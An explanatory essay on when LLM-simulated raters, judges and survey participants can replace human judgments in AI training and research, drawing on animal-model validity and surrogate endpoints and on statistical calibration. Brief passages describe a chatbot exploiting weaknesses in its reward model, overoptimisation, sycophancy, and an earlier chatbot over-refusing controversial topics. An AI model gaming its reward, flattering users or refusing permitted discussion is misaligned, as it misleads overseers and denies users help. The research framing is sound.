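# When simulated human judgments can replace real ones in AI training and oversight: lessons from animal models and surrogate endpoints

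## What simulated human judges are and how medicine tests a stand-in

A simulated human is a language model that produces the responses a person would give, such as a preference between two answers or the next message in a conversation. AI developers use simulated humans because real people are slow and expensive. Medicine has used stand-ins for much longer. Researchers test drugs on animals before patients and use laboratory measurements as signs of health. Over several decades, they have developed criteria for judging whether a stand-in is good enough.

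Take a team that has a thousand pairs of chatbot answers and needs to know, for each pair, which answer a person would prefer. The team can pay crowdworkers, or it can put each pair into a prompt and ask a language model to choose. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, which describes a simulator for research on learning from human feedback, put the price of the simulated option at $6 per thousand judgments, a fiftieth of what human annotation cost. They also compared the choices. GPT-4, working from a single prompt, agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time. (Coin flips would agree half the time.)

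By that measure, the language model performs like another human annotator. Whether the team should trust its choices depends on how the team plans to use them.

### Where a simulated human can enter

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes the standard way of training a chatbot on people's preferences. A developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on good answers that people wrote. Then people compare pairs of the model's answers, because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. In one pair from the survey, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change.

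From thousands of such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a gap of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, subtracting a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifts far from where it started. Without the penalty, the chatbot may learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Liu and colleagues call the reward model a "surrogate objective". The developer optimises its score as a proxy for the real aim, which is good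 answers.

Next, raters evaluate the new chatbot by comparing its answers with those of an older or rival system. After release, people read samples of conversations, approve risky actions and look into complaints.

A simulated human can replace a person at almost any of these points. As a rater, it supplies the comparisons that train the reward model, and its labels are then called AI feedback. A language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater is usually called an LLM judge when the scores are used for evaluation. A simulated user takes the person's side of the conversation when developers train or test a chatbot over many turns.

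The remaining roles are in oversight. Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge picks the winner. The judge is meant to be human, but experimenters can use a language model instead. Researchers also have a weaker model supervise a stronger one, as a substitute for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. After an agent is released, a monitoring model can review its actions in place of a human reviewer.

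The same bias can do more harm in training than in evaluation. An LLM judge that slightly favors long answers makes an evaluation slightly inaccurate. If a simulated rater has that bias, the reward model learns to treat length as part of quality, and reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards longer answers for as long as training runs.

### Willner's three validities

Psychiatry faced a version of this problem with animals. A rat cannot report a low mood, and in the early 1980s the causes of depression were themselves in dispute, so researchers could not confirm that a rat was "depressed" by checking that its condition had the right cause. Willner (1984), in *The validity of animal models of depression*, reviewed eighteen such models and assessed them for three kinds of validity. According to Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric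 disorders*, he took one of the three, construct validity, from Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's work on psychological tests for people some thirty years earlier. Researchers have lately applied the same idea to language models.

**Face validity** means that the stand-in looks like the thing it stands for. Willner wanted the shared symptoms to be specific to depression and to occur together in some real group of patients, and the animal should show nothing that patients do not. Antidepressants should also work in the animal as they do in patients, over repeated doses.

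A stand-in has **construct validity** if it behaves as it does for the same reasons as the thing it stands for. In *Model validity for preclinical studies in precision medicine*, Tadenev and Burgess (2019) ask whether the condition arises "for the right reasons". Willner's conditions are stricter. Researchers must be able to interpret both the animal's behaviour and the human symptom unambiguously, the two must be homologous, and both theory and evidence must establish the symptom's place in depression.

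**Predictive validity** means that results with the stand-in predict results in the real target. Willner gave specific criteria for animal models of depression. A good model responds to chemically diverse antidepressants. It doesn't miss drugs that work (errors of omission) or respond to drugs that don't (errors of commission). Ideally, the drugs that are most potent in patients are also the most potent in the animal.

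A test should be judged on both the good compounds it misses and the bad ones it passes, because either error is easy to avoid alone. A test that passes every compound, for example, never misses a good one. One of the oldest screens for antidepressants, which Willner rejected, made both errors. Reserpine makes animals cold and immobile, with drooping eyelids, and laboratories looked for compounds that reversed these effects. The screen detected the older antidepressants that had inspired it, but missed mianserin and trazodone, two newer ones with a different structure. It also wrongly passed antihistamines, beta-blockers and LSD.

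### Learned helplessness, judged three ways

The best-known model in Willner's review did much better, and its later history shows how much the three validities can differ for a single model. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the original experiment, which Seligman and Maier published in 1967. Dogs in one group received electric shocks that they could end by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with a dog in the first, and its shocks began and ended at the same moments as its partner's, whatever it did. A third group received no shocks. Later, all the dogs were put in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping a low hurdle. The dogs that had been able to end their shocks learned this easily, as did the dogs that had received none, but the dogs that had had no control over their shocks failed to learn.

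Since the first two groups had received identical shocks, only control over the shocks could explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered and had stopped trying. Seligman later proposed that a similar belief underlies depression in people.

Willner rated the model's predictive validity as good. Several days of treatment with different types of antidepressants reversed the helplessness, and so did electroconvulsive shock. Chronic treatment with sedatives, stimulants, anti-anxiety drugs or antipsychotics did not. Nobody had yet tried antihistamines, which often produce false positives in other tests.

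He had serious doubts about its face validity. Helpless animals move less, eat less and lose weight, much as depressed patients may, but as researchers catalogued more symptoms, it became harder to say which patients the animals resembled. Their passivity was most like the depressive phase of bipolar disorder. By the classifications of the time, however, depressions of that type did not come with marked anxiety or respond to psychological treatment. Uncontrollable shock does make animals anxious, and an experimenter can cure their helplessness by forcing them to discover that escape works.

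Willner found every step in the case for construct validity contested: whether the animals were really "helpless", whether people entered the same state, and whether that state was central to depression. Later versions of the human theory moved further from the animal model because they gave a large role to how people explain their failures to themselves. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* (Gencturk and Unal, 2024) points out that nobody can assess such beliefs in a rodent.

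The explanation of the animal's behaviour later changed, and Baratta, Seligman and Maier now hold roughly the opposite of what two of them believed in 1967. The effect had always worn off within two or three days, which was odd if the animals had learned it. Work on rats eventually suggested that prolonged shock produces passivity by default, through serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem. An animal can learn that it has control, and a region at the front of the brain then suppresses the passivity. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe the decisive experiment. José Amat and colleagues silenced that region in rats while the rats were ending their own shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to turn it, but a day later, in a new task, they were as passive as rats that had never had any control.

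So for decades a laboratory could have sorted antidepressants fairly well with a model whose standard explanation was backwards. This supports judging stand-ins by their predictions and worrying less about why they work. Tadenev and Burgess lean this way for drug testing, calling predictive validity arguably the most important of the three. van der Staay, Arndt and Nordquist (2009), in *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders*, put construct validity first and give face validity little weight. They object to relying on prediction because a model chosen for its response to existing drugs may fail to detect a treatment that works on a new principle.

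Which view is right depends on how closely the next use will resemble past ones. A stand-in's track record is enough to justify similar uses, but a different use requires some reason to think that the stand-in and the target work alike. Van der Staay and colleagues add that an animal model is valid only for a specific use.

### The same tests for a simulated rater

The AlpacaFarm agreement figures are evidence of face validity because they show that GPT-4's labels look like an annotator's labels. But a single GPT-4 prompt was too consistent, and experiments with it could diverge from experiments with people. Dubois and colleagues therefore built a pool of thirteen simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. Other researchers test likeness by asking people to tell simulated responses from real ones. Face validity is the easiest of the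 three validities for a system trained on enormous amounts of human writing to achieve, and probably the least informative.

One can test a judge's construct validity by changing an answer in a known way and checking whether the verdict changes as it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) runs this test on seven LLM judges in four domains. Human annotators decide which edits should change the verdict, because otherwise one language model would be grading another. If a judge picks an essay because it is better argued, it should change its choice when someone damages the argument. If it doesn't, it was probably responding to something else, perhaps length or polish, no matter how often it had agreed with people before.

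Simulated labels have predictive validity if they lead to the same decision that human labels would. Dubois and colleagues trained and evaluated a set of methods twice, once with simulated feedback and once with human feedback, and ranked the methods each time. The two rankings correlated at 0.98, where 1 means identical order. A researcher choosing a method would have reached nearly the same conclusion with simulated feedback, for far less money.

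Willner's two errors also occur when language models stand in for people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison in which language models replaced the participants in 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, which suggests few errors of omission. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Counting only the reproduced effects would miss these errors of commission.

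### Surrogate and true endpoints

Medicine also uses a second kind of stand-in, which replaces the outcome being measured rather than the patient. A surrogate endpoint is a measure that a clinical trial uses instead of the outcome that matters to patients, which is called the true endpoint. For example, doctors might record heart rhythm instead of waiting to see who survives. Surrogates make trials faster and cheaper, but even one that closely tracks good health can mislead researchers about a particular drug.

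*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the distinction to AI products, using a customer-support agent as the example. An LLM judge scores whether each reply resolves the customer's problem. The company cares whether the problem is actually resolved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact within seven days.

A simulated rater is a stand-in of both kinds. It replaces a human rater, and the preference it reports replaces the answer's effect on the user. Human annotation already involves the second substitution, because an annotator's preference is only a proxy for what helps the user. Even perfect imitation of annotators would leave the gap between their preferences and what helps the user unchanged.

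Researchers disagree about how far to rely on simulated people. One view is that simulated judgments can replace human ones wherever both have led to the same decisions, as they did in AlpacaFarm. Hullman and colleagues are more cautious about studies meant to confirm a hypothesis, where they think simulated responses can supplement human data if researchers use a sample of real responses to correct them. Schulz and Scheuber hold that, until better evidence exists, trials of psychological treatments on language models only forecast how people would respond.

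## The case for letting simulated judgments replace human ones

Simulated judgments have a low standard to meet because human raters often disagree. AlpacaFarm's annotators agreed with one another only about two times in three, even though Dubois and colleagues had tested 34 candidates and kept the 16 whose choices best matched the researchers' own. Simulated feedback also cut the cost of an experiment from $3,150 to $70 and the time from days to hours.

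The case for replacing such raters requires only that simulated raters do no worse than the people they replace, even if they are sometimes wrong. A developer can check this by doing the same job both ways and comparing the results. Researchers have done so several times, and simulated labels have often matched human ones. If the results are the same, the argument goes, there is no reason to pay more for human labels.

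Another attraction of simulated raters is that a developer can read their instructions. Nobody can work out what goal tens of thousands of human choices imply. Partly for this reason, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced some of those choices with a short list of written principles.

### AI feedback, step by step

Anthropic, an AI company, had used crowdworkers' feedback to train a chatbot to be helpful and harmless, but it often refused to discuss anything controversial because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Bai and colleagues at the company wanted a chatbot that would explain why it refused harmful requests, and they trained it without any human labels of harm.

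Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers took a chatbot trained with human feedback to be helpful and nothing else, and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers, such as asking for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The chatbot usually complied. They then asked it to criticise its answer using one of their principles and rewrite the answer accordingly. After several rounds, with principles drawn at random, they trained a fresh model on the final rewrites.

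In the second stage, a language model did the rater's job. The newly trained chatbot wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a second model read the request, both answers and one of sixteen principles, then chose between the answers in a multiple-choice format. One principle was to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each option, so the labels reflected how close each choice was. They collected 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and trained a reward model on both. They then ran reinforcement learning as they would have with human labels.

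Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels, and about as helpful. However, the test favoured AI feedback because the rival chatbot had been trained for a different goal. Its human labels came from workers who simply picked the more harmless answer, whereas Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers in the test to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. A new goal requires new human labels, but with AI feedback Bai and colleagues could instead rewrite a sentence in the AI's instructions, and they did so again when some of their chatbots turned out to be too preachy.

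Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a cleaner comparison at Google. They trained pairs of chatbots from the same starting model by the same procedure. One chatbot in each pair learned from existing human labels and the other from labels by PaLM 2, a Google language model. For each pair of answers, PaLM 2 explained which was better and why. The researchers then fed the explanation back to it and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the better answer. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so PaLM 2 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

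People then judged the chatbots on three tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred the chatbot trained on AI feedback to the starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human feedback 73%. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two trained chatbots directly, they had no clear preference. On the third task, they rated 88% of the AI-feedback chatbot's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback chatbot and 64% for the starting model. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

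The AI and human labels differed more than the chatbots trained on them did. With the best prompts, PaLM 2 agreed with the human labels on 78% of the summary pairs about which annotators had been confident. Agreement was about 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness, yet people found the chatbot trained on PaLM 2's labels more harmless than the one trained on human labels. Using the smallest version of PaLM 2 as the rater cut agreement on summaries from 78% to 63%, but the resulting chatbot still beat the starting model 68% of the time, not clearly worse than the 71% achieved with the larger rater.

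A likely reason is that a reward model learns from thousands of labels at once, so scattered errors largely cancel. Errors that all lean the same way don't cancel, and a rater could have a high agreement rate and still make errors of that kind. Agreement on single labels is thus only a loose guide to what training on them will do. (It isn't worthless: in another of the Google tests, the labels that agreed better with people also produced the better chatbot.)

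The models in these experiments are far behind current ones, and AI feedback has since become a common tool. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues treat it as an extension of the standard method and a cheaper substitute for human labels, though they say some human labels are still needed to maintain quality. Lee and colleagues themselves made an exception for fields such as medicine, law and employment, where they would keep carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

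### Choosing between training methods

Developers also use feedback to decide which training method to adopt. AlpacaFarm was built to inform that decision, using thirteen simulated annotators designed to resemble human raters. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differed in format and in the number of worked examples, and two told the model to favour long or short answers.

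Dubois and colleagues used such a pool, and flipped a quarter of its training labels, to match human inconsistency, even though one GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority more often (68% of the time, against 65% for the pool). They measured inconsistency by how often a single label differed from the majority of three others by the same kind of rater. The rate was 35% for people, 10% for GPT-4, 26% for the pool, and 43% for the pool with flipped labels.

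Chatbots trained on human labels improved up to a point and then got worse as training pushed their scores higher, a pattern called overoptimisation. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, they kept improving, so a researcher relying on that prompt would have trained for too long and chosen the wrong method. The noisy pool reproduced the human pattern, mostly because of the flipped labels. Dubois and colleagues had tried several flipping rates and picked the lowest that produced the decline, so they needed the human result to build a simulator that matched it.

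They then compared whole methods, each an intervention on the same starting model. Agreement on single labels can't show whether simulated and human feedback would favour the same interventions. Two raters may agree on most pairs and still rank two methods differently if they disagree about the kind of answer one method tends to produce.

The table gives the share of answers that raters preferred to Davinci003's. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. Best-of-1024 generates 1,024 answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, and expert iteration trains the chatbot on answers selected this way. Binary FeedME trains the chatbot on the preferred answer from each labelled pair. The two supervised models learned from example answers and received no feedback, so only the raters differ between their columns.

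| System | Simulated feedback and raters | Human feedback and raters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings covers eleven systems, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and a raw language model with no training in following instructions. Almost any sensible rater would rank GPT-4 first and the raw model last. Among only the systems that Dubois and colleagues trained, the correlation is 0.94.

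Only four methods were tested with both simulated and human feedback. They ranked in the same order under both, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Two more methods did badly during development, and the researchers never tried them with human feedback. This design therefore could not have revealed whether the simulator had wrongly rejected a good method, which Willner would have called an error of omission.

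This is still better evidence than label agreement, but it doesn't apply to every other decision. When people judged a chatbot that PPO had trained on the noisy pool's labels, it won 43% of comparisons, no better than the 44% won by the model it started from. Training on labels from a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt gave 50%, and training on human labels gave 55%. So the noisy pool was best for comparing methods but bad for training a chatbot to release. Dubois and colleagues recommend finding the best method in simulation and then training it on human feedback. Some settings also need to change for that final training. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was ten times as strong with human labels.

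### Predicting experiments on people

The broadest evidence for simulated judgments comes from social science. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. In a typical experiment, some participants read a message about a topic such as vaccines, others don't, and everyone answers the same questions. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect. All 70 teams had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

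Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans, along with the materials from each real experiment, and had it estimate how those people would answer. They calculated treatment effects from the simulated answers and compared them with 476 real effects, measured on 105,165 participants. The correlation, which other researchers have since reanalysed, was 0.85, and human forecasters were no more accurate.

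After an adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual effects. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in effects that GPT-4 predicted, which is about 83%. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper in favour of simulated research subjects, overstates this share as 91%.

A correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4's predictions had roughly this problem. The economist Steve Bickley, writing about the version of the study published in *Nature*, notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A campaign could use such predictions to choose between messages, but not to decide whether the better message is worth paying for.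 Combining GPT-4's predictions with people's predictions gave more accurate forecasts than either alone.

Other studies support the same conclusion. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked models to forecast the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5, its predecessor, was 0.07. Such a large increase from one model to the next encourages people who expect simulations to improve as models do.

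Field experiments are a harder test than surveys because they record what people do in real settings, and people don't always act on their survey answers. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy across 276 field experiments. Accuracy was lower for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

Simulations can also imitate particular people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for up to two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports that the simulations reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves two weeks later. This is a fair standard because nobody answers a long questionnaire identically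 twice, but it means the raw match was lower than 85%. For instance, if people repeated 80% of their own answers, a simulation would score 85% by matching 68% of their original answers.

Newer work on such "digital twins" has been less encouraging. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which the twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they simulated. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants a simulation to answer for a particular user, but less to a developer who needs a crowd's average preference, because errors about individuals may cancel out.

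### Could the models have memorised the answers?

GPT-4 had been trained on a large part of the internet, including many published experiments. It might have been reproducing their results from memory rather than predicting them, in which case its accuracy would not show that it could predict the results of new experiments.

Hewitt and colleagues checked this by separately analyzing studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation for those studies was 0.90, so accuracy did not fall when recall was impossible. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes another experiment, in which the model predicted overall patterns of response to new questions months before anyone answered them. GPT-4 had invented some of the personality traits in that experiment from an oven manual.

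This worry applies to some AI feedback studies more than others. Lee and colleagues measured agreement on public datasets of human preferences, which PaLM 2 could have been trained on. Their main result is less exposed because people judged newly written answers. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers also labelled answers from a newly trained model, so there were no published labels for a model to memorize.

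Memorising particular results therefore doesn't explain the successes. GPT-4 had certainly read many similar experiments, but so had the human experts, and learning from similar cases is an ordinary way to forecast. However, forecasts made this way are harder to trust on unfamiliar kinds of cases. A simulated rater will have to judge such cases whenever a new chatbot writes answers unlike those of its predecessors.

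The check is also getting harder to repeat. In *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), Hewitt explains that newer models have more recent studies in their training data and can search the web during a test. Researchers may have to build an archive of experiments that have never been online.

### Are the remaining obstacles tractable?

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge five kinds of problems with simulated people. The first is a lack of diversity. In one game, a player names a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and gets 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. People's choices varied widely, with a median of 17, but language models almost always chose 19 or 20. The second is bias, by which they mean systematic error about particular groups of people. A simulation would be wrong if it made most American pharmacists men, since about 60% are women, or if it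 made half of all chief executives women to avoid a stereotype.

The third is sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that please the user. It comes from the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant, and it may explain why GPT-4 is more trusting than people are in experiments on trust. The fourth, "alienness", is when humanlike answers have unhumanlike causes, which is a failure of construct validity. Finally, simulations may not generalise to populations or questions that researchers have not studied.

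They call these problems tractable largely because most studies had tried only a few of the available remedies. Many had just told the model to be, for example, a 40-year-old Hispanic man, which encourages stereotyped answers. Park and colleagues used interviews to give models much more detail, which reduced the differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Asking a model to predict people's answers as an expert would, instead of playing a person, may reduce sycophancy. Researchers can also train a model on real participants' responses. One team did this with data from 160 experiments, and its model outperformed existing theories of human cognition.

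This is a good argument about the first three problems. More varied prompts and better training data are ordinary engineering, and a developer can measure whether they help. But progress in AI won't necessarily solve even these problems by itself, because a model that improves as an assistant may get worse at imitating its users. Anthis and colleagues point out that companies train their models to be agreeable and inoffensive, which real people often aren't.

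Alienness and generalisation are harder to solve. Anthis told Miller that solving them may require a general theory of how language models work, which nobody has. Without one, a simulated rater's past agreement with people justifies using it only for similar tasks, just as an animal model's track record supports only similar uses.

In social science, even the optimists recommend limited uses for now. Anthis and colleagues favour pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than following up a false lead. Hewitt would simulate a study of vaccine messages before running it, but told Miller that for most uses researchers don't yet have reason to be confident that a model's past successes will carry over.

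## The case for using simulated judgments only alongside human data

Hullman and colleagues accept that simulated and human judgments often agree, but argue that agreement in one setting does not justify replacing people in another where nobody has compared the two. They would keep collecting human answers to the question being studied and use simulated answers to make the resulting estimates more precise.

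Hullman and colleagues worry most about errors that correlate with whatever a researcher is comparing. Suppose people would give two chatbots the same average score, but an LLM judge scores the wordier one half a point too high and the terser one half a point too low. The judge's errors average zero, but its scores show a false one-point lead for the wordier chatbot. If the judge overrated both chatbots equally, the errors would cancel in the comparison. High accuracy offers little protection. In a study by Naoki Egami and colleagues, which Hullman and colleagues cite, simulated labels were 90% accurate, but a regression on those labels was still off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

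The economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues worked out when simulated answers can replace human ones. The model must not have seen the test material in training, and its errors must not change any average the analysis depends on. Researchers can rule out prior exposure by using a model with published training data or by studying material newer than the model. But to check the averages, they need human answers to the question they are studying, and if they have enough of those, they don't need the simulation.

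### Three strategies

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three ways of using simulated people. In **validate then simulate**, researchers show that a model reproduces some human results and then use it alone on related questions. They think this can support exploratory work but not a study meant to confirm a hypothesis.

Validation evidence is often weaker than it looks. In the comparison covering 156 published experiments, models reproduced most of the main effects but also produced many that people had not shown. For one model, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. A high agreement rate can also come entirely from null results. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether simulated participants reproduced differences between groups of people in their responses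 to foreign-policy scenarios. Human and simulated results matched in 91 of 108 comparisons, and in all 91 neither showed a significant difference. The simulation reproduced none of the six differences that appeared in people.

AI researchers follow the same strategy when they check an LLM judge against some human scores, report high agreement and then run statistical tests on the judge's scores alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that this produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that even a slight bias becomes statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

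In **simulate then validate**, researchers try many studies on simulated people and run only the promising ones on real people. A false lead then wastes a study rather than producing a wrong conclusion. This can help researchers choose what to test, provided that the simulation is more likely to predict an effect when it is real than when it isn't. Suppose 10 of 100 hypotheses are true, and a model predicts an effect for 81% of the true ones and 83% of the false ones. It would pass about 8 true hypotheses and 75 false ones, so about one in ten of the human studies that followed would succeed, no better than if researchers had chosen hypotheses at random.

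That example combines the highest rates from the 156 experiments, and some of the effects that people didn't show may be real ones that the original studies were too small to detect. Simulations do better at predicting the direction of an effect. Zhu and colleagues found that simulated and human groups moved in the same direction in five of six comparisons. Hullman and colleagues describe another set of experiments in which a model got 10 of 12 directions right and two of the smaller effects wrong. Researchers most need help with small effects, which are common in social science, but simulations may be least helpful there.

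**Statistical calibration** requires human answers in the main study. Researchers collect simulated answers to many cases and human answers to some, then use the cases that have both to correct the estimate. Of the three strategies, Hullman and colleagues consider only this one suitable for confirming a hypothesis without relying on human data alone.

### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known form of calibration comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, who adapted a method long used in survey sampling. Let Y be a person's answer to a case and f the simulated answer to the same case. The average human answer equals the average simulated answer plus the average gap between them. The simulated average is cheap to measure on a large sample of N cases, and the gap can be estimated from a smaller sample of n cases that people have also answered:

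estimate = average of f over N cases + average of (Y − f) over n cases

If the model is biased, the same bias enters the simulated average and, with the opposite sign, the gap. It therefore cancels on average, however bad the model is. When the two samples are independent, their variances add:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new chatbot's answers to the old one's. An LLM judge compares 10,000 pairs of answers and picks the new chatbot 62% of the time. People label another 400 pairs and pick the new chatbot 55% of the time. The judge picks it 61% of the time on the same 400 pairs, which is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 6 = 56%.

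The judge's labels alone would give a 95% interval of 62% plus or minus 1 point, which is precise but probably wrong. The human labels alone give 55% plus or minus 4.9 points. If the judge and the people disagree on a fifth of the 400 pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of 4.4 points, only slightly better than with human labels alone.

With a less accurate judge, the correction can make the estimate worse than the human labels alone, because the gap varies too much from case to case. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the simulated answers a weight, w:

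estimate = average of Y over n cases + w × (average of f over N cases − average of f over n cases)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. Both averages in the brackets estimate the same quantity, so their difference is zero on average. For this reason the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains for evaluations of AI outputs. The weight changes only the variance:

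variance = [Var(Y) − 2w Cov(Y, f) + w² Var(f)]/n + w² Var(f)/N

This is a quadratic in w, and it is smallest when

w = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

Putting that weight back into the variance gives

variance = Var(Y)/n × [1 − r²/(1 + n/N)]

where r is the correlation between human and simulated answers to the same cases. In the chatbot example r is about 0.60 and the best weight is 0.58. The estimate becomes 55.6%, and its margin falls to 4.0 points. Reaching that margin with people alone would take about 607 labels instead of 400.

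With unlimited simulated answers, n/N shrinks to zero and n human labels become as informative as n/(1 − r²) labels would be alone. A hundred labels are then as informative as 133 at a correlation of 0.5, 278 at 0.8 and 526 at 0.9. The quality of the simulated answers matters more than their number. At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand simulated answers already make the hundred human labels as informative as 239, out of a maximum of 278.

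The r in this formula is the correlation for individual judgments, which are much harder to predict than overall results. It is not the 0.98 correlation between AlpacaFarm's rankings of chatbots, or the 0.85 between predicted and actual effects in the study of 70 experiments. If a judge and a human rater each pick the first-listed answer half the time and agree on 65% of pairs, roughly the rate in AlpacaFarm, the correlation is 0.30. Adding the judge's labels to 100 human labels then makes them as informative as 110 human labels.

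The method corrects an estimate, not individual labels. The developer in the example learns that the judge is 6 points too favourable on average, but not which of its 10,000 verdicts were wrong. If the developer trained a reward model on those verdicts, the errors would still be in the training data.

### What the human sample must be like

The guarantee requires, above all, that the human answers come from the population and task of interest, and that the cases people label resemble the ones they don't. If people label only short English conversations, the measured gap between simulated and human answers may be wrong for long conversations in Spanish. The judge may also make different errors on a new chatbot's answers, so a correction measured on the previous chatbot may not apply. Researchers can reweight an unrepresentative sample if they know how it differs from the population.

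Simulated answers did not reliably correct for unrepresentative human samples in a test by Zhu and colleagues. The researchers deliberately drew human samples that overrepresented some kinds of people, then used simulated answers to adjust for the imbalance. Over 120,000 draws, the adjustment brought the estimate closer to the full human result only 40.7% of the time, and the average error increased.

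Developers also need to keep the labels for the correction separate from those used to improve the judge. If they adjust a prompt until it fits 200 human labels, the gap will be smaller on those 200 than elsewhere. Arawjo notes that tools for building LLM judges rarely keep the two sets apart. Very small samples also leave both the gap and the best weight uncertain. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

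Even when all these conditions are met, calibration treats the human answers as correct, so it brings an estimate closer to what raters would say, including any mistakes they share.

### How much the simulated answers add

The main objection to calibration is that the gains have been small. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats simulated answers as "potentially informative observations" and human ones as the gold standard. According to Hullman and colleagues, the study added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.35. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports gains in effective sample size of up to 14% on two large surveys.

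Zhu and colleagues found an even smaller benefit from simulated answers, which worked best at weights of only about 0.11 to 0.12. With a quarter of the human data, the average error was 0.085 at those weights, 0.086 without simulated answers, and 0.100 with simulated answers at full weight.

A recent test on two vaccination trials shows why calibration is safer than replacement, and why calibration may still not be worth the effort. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated the participants of field experiments in Sweden and rural Ghana. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants held back for testing. Four models trained on related trials and surveys estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Depending on the model, a researcher who used it to replace the participants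 could have concluded that the payment raised vaccination greatly or that it lowered it.

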